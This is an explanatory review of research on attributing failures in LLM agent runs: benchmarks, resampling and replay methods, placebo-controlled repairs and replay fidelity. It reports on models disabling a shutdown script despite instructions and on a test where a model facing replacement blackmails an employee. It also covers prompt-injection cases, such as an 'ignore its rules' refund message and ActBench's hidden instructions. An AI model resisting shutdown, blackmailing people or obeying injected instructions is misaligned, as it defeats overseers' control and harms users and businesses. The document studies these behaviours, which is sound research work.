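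*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Either a better decision at the second step or stopping the refund at the third would have prevented the failure. The second step is decisive because it comes earlier.

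The definition has gaps. Like the "but for" test, it identifies no error if either of two errors alone would have ruined the run. If the failure required both errors, the earlier one gets all the blame. The definition also leaves open what counts as a correction. Passing the customer to a human at the first step, instead of looking up the order, would also have prevented the refund, although looking up the order was not a mistake. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a team of agents breaks a requirement about a five-minute walk. One could blame the coordinating agent, which set out the requirements at step 14, or the agent that overlooked them while searching the web at step 16.

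### Finding the step by reading

The easiest way to look for the decisive step is to give a transcript to another model. According to Shah, the best such method in 2025 picked the same step as Who&When's annotators only about 14% of the time. Wang, Wu and colleagues' method, which first works out which steps depend on which, picked the annotators' step in 52% of the runs by automatically designed teams and 29% of those by hand-designed teams. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) improved on the best earlier results by 4.4 and 3.5 percentage points.

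The method asks a model whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning anything. The annotators also relied on judgment, so a perfect score would mean that the method always agreed with their opinions about what would have happened.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) makes its labels by intervention. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects an error and lets the run continue to failure, which has produced 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step. Jin and colleagues tested several methods on its text runs and on the original benchmark:

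| Method | Original Who&When, automatically designed teams | Who&When Pro, text |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the whole transcript at once | 27% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step | 32% | 64% |
| ReCast, trained to spot faulty steps from a language model's internal activity | 45% | 91% |

For the second column, ReCast trained on other runs from the same benchmark. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which also uses Who&When Pro, leaves out runs by single agents because scores on them are nearly saturated.

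Some of these high scores may be poor evidence of debugging ability. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 of the benchmark's runs by ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found one. An earlier step records that the book is not there, and nobody could establish the error without reading that step. Yet a simple classifier given the words of only one step at a time picked the faulty step in all 311 runs, evidently because the injected errors have a recognisable style.

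A second giveaway was that the agent's written reasoning stopped at the step with the injected error in 310 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained four models on these runs, and all scored at least 99.7%, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1 without this training. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while untrained models' scores fell by at most 9.

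On another benchmark, AFTraj, which mixes injected errors with natural ones, a one-step classifier tied with GPT-4.1:

| | Injected errors (108 runs) | Natural errors (55 runs) | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees one step | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

With equal numbers of injected and natural errors, GPT-4.1 would have led by 51% to 43%. All the coding failures are injected, so the two kinds of run also differ in subject, and the injection may not explain the whole contrast. Still, an engineer whose agents make their own mistakes has little reason to choose a method based on its score on injected errors.

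### Letting the agent choose again

Shah's method, Causal Agent Replay, tests a step by rerunning it:

1. Restore the state from which the agent acted at step k, with all earlier steps as recorded.
2. Have the same model choose step k again.
3. Let the run continue to the end, with new choices at every later step.
4. Repeat this many times and record how often the outcome is bad.
5. Compare that rate with the original outcome, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

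Suppose the support agent, on reading the customer's message, decides to refund 60% of the time and always carries out its decision. The original run ended badly, and resampling gives

| Step resampled | Bad outcomes | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| 2. Decide whether to refund | 60% | −40 points |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

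Looking up the order at step 1 had nothing to do with the failure, but it seems to matter as much as step 2 because a run that restarts from step 1 also makes the decision at step 2 again. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, which here is step 2.

The step the rule picks can depend on how many continuations one samples. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance of noticing its mistake at step 4 and cancelling the refund. With 20 continuations per step, the method would almost certainly miss this effect and pick step 2, but with 1,000 it would detect the effect and pick step 4, even though a new decision at step 2 is twenty times as likely to prevent the failure. Reporting the whole table avoids this problem.

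Resampling shows only where the run could have turned out differently. Causal Agent Replay has four other interventions for finding what influenced the agent's choice: forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result, editing the history and swapping the model. For example, removing the customer's instruction to ignore the rules would show how often the agent gives a refund without it.

When two steps cause a failure together, testing them one at a time counts some of the effect twice. Shah built an artificial run to check this. It has three steps and fails only if the first two both go wrong, as they did in the original run. Each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled, and the third step is irrelevant. The method can hold either faulty step as it was and resample the other:

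| Faulty steps held | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
| One | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Whichever faulty step comes first in the order adds 21 points and the other adds 70, so each has a Shapley value of 0.455. The program estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the three steps, which add up to roughly the correct total of 0.91. Resampling from a given step onwards gives effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which add up to far more than the total. The latest-step rule would assign blame only to the second step, and Who&When's definition only to the first.

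This test shows that the calculation works when the answer is known, but not how accurate the method is on real agents, whose runs may have dozens of steps.

### Repairs and placebos

Other methods replace a step with a better one instead of resampling it. DoVer, by Ming Ma and colleagues (2025), edits a plan or message at a saved point and resumes the run. REFLECT, by Xiaofeng Lin and colleagues (2026), inserts a proposed repair as a message in the recorded conversation and reruns the agent.

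A successful repair is weaker evidence about the cause of the failure than it seems, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, and a helpful enough message could rescue a run from almost any step. REFLECT therefore includes runs with a placebo message and runs that apply the repair at the wrong step.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a placebo to score diagnoses. A model reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. It cannot pass the agent any advice, because the procedure discards explanatory text from the action. The score is

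causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after replaying the original action

with five continuations for each rate. The control matters, because when the researchers restarted runs at random steps without changing anything, 28% of the continuations succeeded. Of 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair, 51 percentage points over 62 failures, but no difference between any two models was statistically reliable.

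In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed different repairs, including these:

| Step | Replacement | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up one of the orders | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
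| 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

The run could have been rescued at either step 34 or step 43. An annotator who had to name one of them would have marked the other wrong. With only five continuations, chance also has a large effect. Replaying the original actions succeeded three times from step 42 but only once from step 43.

Agreement with other models was a poor substitute for testing a repair. In 87% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth in causal repair.

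A model that diagnoses a run after it ends can also use the failure as evidence about what went wrong. Canale and Soulis had four of the models watch the same runs live, without knowing the outcome, and let each replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's average repair fell from 45 to 31 points, apparently in part because it often stepped in too early and left the agent free to repeat its mistake. The other three models showed no reliable difference.

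### Does the replay match the run?

All these methods assume that the restored run is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on an agent benchmark in which tools fail at random. They took snapshots in 24 situations, restored each five times, and continued the runs with fixed rules instead of a language model. The live run and the restored copies started from the same random seed.

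The five copies agreed with one another in all 24 situations. But they diverged from the live run in 9 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. That is about as often as unrelated random draws would diverge.

The snapshots had left out the position in the stream of random numbers. As with a language model's tokens, restarting from the same seed partway through a run assigns the draws to the wrong steps. Every copy has the same error, so comparing copies with each other cannot reveal it. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 situations matched the live run. Rebuilding the state by replaying all the earlier steps also worked.

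In this experiment, the divergence never changed the final result because the rules retried failed tools until they worked, so a check of final results would have missed it. It is unknown how much such a divergence would alter a language model's choices.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want two kinds of evidence from anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history. The first is a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the live run when nothing has changed. The second is a comparison of continuations from the same state, with histories that differ only in the thing blamed. They found no such agreement rate in the work on Causal Agent Replay, DoVer, REFLECT or Who&When Pro. ReplayRCA comes closer, because its simulated company has no randomness of its own, and the program replays every earlier action and checks that each result is identical before changing anything.

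In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues (2026) took wrong claims from language models' own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the same claims appeared as their own reasoning. Changing only the history revealed how much the source of an error mattered, which a transcript alone could not have shown.

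Editing the history doesn't reveal the whole effect of an error that also changed the world. If the agent has already issued the refund, deleting the refund from its history produces a situation that could never arise, with the money gone and no record of it. To find the whole effect, the engineer has to restore the run to a point before the refund.

Exact replay may also be impossible with a model on someone else's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with identical seeds to one hosted model, and none of the four repeats they could compare reproduced the original answer. On a server they controlled, all 34 repeats reproduced it. Shah explains that a hosted model's output can vary even when its sampler always picks the most likely token, because the arithmetic depends slightly on which other requests the server is handling. An engineer who uses such a model can estimate how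 often a changed run would succeed, but cannot replay this run with the same random variation.

### Which sentences of reasoning matter

Resampling is easier when a run consists only of written reasoning, because there are no tools or files to restore. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar and colleagues used it to measure how much each sentence affects a model's final answer. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence and had the model continue 100 times. They compared the answers that followed the original sentence with those that followed a sentence of different meaning. If 80% of answers are correct after "Let me check this another way" and 30% after other sentences, the model's chance of success depends heavily on that sentence.

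Without the condition about meaning, an important sentence could appear to have no effect, because a model often writes the same thing again in other words. The sentences with the largest effects were typically those in which the model made a plan or went back to reconsider. Sentences that carried out a calculation usually mattered less, perhaps because the plan had already determined the calculation.

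*Thought Branches* (2025), by many of the same researchers, deals with ideas that return after being deleted. For example, a model may restate a plan two sentences after it is removed, much as a second component in a neural network can take over from one that researchers disable. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. Important planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. Inserting sentences written by someone else had smaller and less stable effects than choosing among sentences the model wrote itself.

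One study applied resampling to test scenarios in which a model that is about to be replaced can blackmail an employee. The model's reasoning sometimes includes sentences about its own survival. Resampling those sentences had little effect on whether the model went on to blackmail the employee, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive.

This is good evidence that the written sentences did not drive the decision, but weaker evidence about self-preservation in general. The prompt might directly affect the decision and also make the model write about survival, without the writing affecting the decision. Testing that requires changing the prompt.

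### From labels to causes

Companies that run agents usually want to prevent future failures as well as explain the last one. Many researchers start with a taxonomy of failure types and have people or models label transcripts. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST, a taxonomy for teams of agents, describes 14 failure modes across more than 1,600 transcripts. According to the paper, the MAST findings suggest that poor coordination and design do as much harm as errors by individual models.

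Such counts are useful for deciding what to monitor but have the same weakness as the delivery company's failure reports. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that MAST reports frequent verification failures in successful runs. The MAST paper also reports trials of redesigned whole systems, with improvements of 9.4% and 15.6%. These trials are evidence for the redesigns but do not test the labels on individual runs.

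A pattern in the labels may come from the benchmark. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied ActBench, a collection of tests in which an attacker hides instructions where an agent will read them. In 84.9% of the runs that ended in unsafe behaviour, the instructions had arrived in a response from an online service. That looks like a reason to concentrate on online services, until one counts the tests:

| Where the instructions were | Share of tests | Attacks | Unsafe runs | Success rate of attacks |
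|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response from a service | 84.6% | 13,500 | 7,810 | 58% |
| Local files, memory or tool descriptions | 15.4% | 2,460 | 1,389 | 56% |

The attacks worked about equally often in both places. If the benchmark had divided its attacks evenly, services would have accounted for about 51% of the unsafe runs. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimated an odds ratio of 1.15, with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore consistent with a higher risk from services, a lower risk or no difference.

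Replays can connect labels to causes if researchers run enough of them. In 33 of the failures in ReplayRCA, some of the information was in images, such as a photographed form with a handwritten correction. In 17 of these, the agent never opened an image. The models' repairs raised the success rate by an average of 50 points in those cases, compared with 28 points where the agent had opened images. Two of the models could not process images but still did well, because a good repair often made the agent open one. These results support making agents open every attachment.

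These figures do not measure the share of all failures that such a remedy would prevent. Canale and Soulis began with 124 clean failures and kept the 62 that recurred reliably, because a failure that disappears on a second attempt can't be used to test repairs. A company that wanted to know the share for its own agents would have to replay a random sample of their failures.

### Why did models resist shutdown?

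The most direct way to explain a pattern is to vary one suspected cause over many runs. One example comes from a dispute about shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Palisade had told the models to allow the shutdown, but some disabled the shutdown script and carried on.

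One possible explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown is that they were trying to preserve themselves. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda proposed that the instructions were ambiguous. The models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which took priority. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning suggested that it regarded the problems as its main goal. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added a statement that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, stopped resisting.

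So for these models, in this setting, the unclear priority was necessary for the resistance. Whether a tendency towards self-preservation was necessary too is a separate matter:

| | Priority unclear | Priority clear |
|---|---|---|
| Models with such a tendency | Resist | Comply |
| Models without it | ? | Comply |

If models without the tendency would also resist when the priority is unclear, the tendency is irrelevant. If they would comply, the resistance requires both the tendency and the unclear priority, like a failure that requires both a dirty camera and an outdated map. Clarifying the instructions removes the resistance in either case. The reasoning that Rajamanoharan and Nanda read supports the first possibility, but as the blackmail experiment showed, what a model writes about its motives may have little connection to what it does.

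Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade replied with a larger set of experiments, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). They varied how clearly the prompt told models to allow the shutdown, how strongly it suggested that the model's survival was at stake, and where the instruction appeared. All three affected how often models interfered. Some models still interfered when the instructions explicitly forbade it, in up to 97% of runs in some conditions, so unclear instructions cannot fully explain every model's behavior. The effect of the survival wording is some evidence for self-preservation, although the wording might also prompt a model to act out a familiar story about a machine that refuses to be shut down.

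The experiment with clearer instructions also helps explain single runs, because it puts a lower limit on the probability of necessity. Suppose a model did not resist in any of 100 runs with the clearer prompt. Its true rate of resistance with that prompt could still be up to about 3%. If the model resists in 80% of runs when the priority is unclear, the probability of necessity is at least 1 − 3/80, or about 96%. If it resists in only 5% of those runs, the probability could be as low as 1 − 3/5, or 40%.
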